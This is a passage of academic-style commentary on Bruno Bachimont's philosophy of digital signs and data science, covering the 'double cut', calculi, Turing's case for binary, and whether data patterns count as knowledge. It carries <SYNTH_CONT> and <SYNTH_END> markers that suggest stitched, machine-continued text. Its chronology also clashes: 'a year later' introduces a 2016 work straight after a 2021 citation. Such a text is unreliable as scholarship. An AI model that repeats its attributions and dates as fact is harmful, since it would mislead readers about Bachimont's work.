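Separating the questions is an improvement because it makes clear that each needs its own evidence. In 2004 Bachimont went straight from the properties of formal signs to the way people picture the world.

In science, Bachimont contrasts measurements with data. Physicists use the same theory to build a thermometer and to interpret its readings. No such common theory connects the steps of data science. Analysts collect records from different sources, process them with methods that would work on any table of figures, and display the results using the conventions of map-making. Bachimont considers this the strength of the approach because it lets people compare things that their disciplines had kept apart, but it also leaves unclear what the results are evidence of.

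The older idea of autotheticity returns as a "double cut", meaning that the digital symbol is independent of both its material and its meaning. The same file can be stored on a hard disk or a DVD, and software can decode the same bits as an image or a sound. According to Anquetil and Pignier (2021), in *Des textes au sens. Ce que les innovations technologiques ne prouvent pas*, Bachimont later described the units of calculation as *calculi* (Latin for "pebbles"), signs of nothing and for nobody.

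The material half of this is hard to reconcile with the theory of the support, in which the material matters. A 1946 report by Turing, quoted by Collomb, suggests a way to reconcile them. Turing recommended binary notation partly because electronic valves could easily produce and distinguish two sizes of pulse. Engineers thus chose the signs to suit the material, and a file can move freely between disks only because engineers keep making each new material behave in the same way.

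A year later, Bachimont (2016), in *Traces, calcul et interprétation*, restated the contrast with writing. A page puts things side by side and leaves each of them visible, whereas a "calculating synthesis" absorbs them into a result, as an average salary hides the individual salaries. He also describes the lack of memory differently, saying that data are often traces of something but that analysts deliberately ignore where they came from. Someone who counts the words in a text discards whether each was in the title or a footnote. Critics had objected that data are never simply given, because somebody has to construct them. Bachimont agrees, but replies that analysts know this and can do their calculations without it. This is easier to defend than the claim of 2004, because it attributes the forgetting to what people do with files. It also allows for a remedy, and he recommends displays that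 let analysts trace a striking pattern back to the groups of data behind it.

He also argues that data science can teach people only what they already know, because with no theory to connect a pattern to the world, analysts can make sense of it only by recognising something familiar. This overlooks that analysts routinely find a pattern in one half of the records and test it on the other half. They can learn that a surprising pattern is reliable without being able to explain it. Bachimont would answer that reliability does not make a pattern intelligible, since for him intelligibility requires giving reasons in language. But in his habilitation he had defined knowledge as a capacity to act, and by that definition a reliable prediction counts as knowledge even if nobody understands it.
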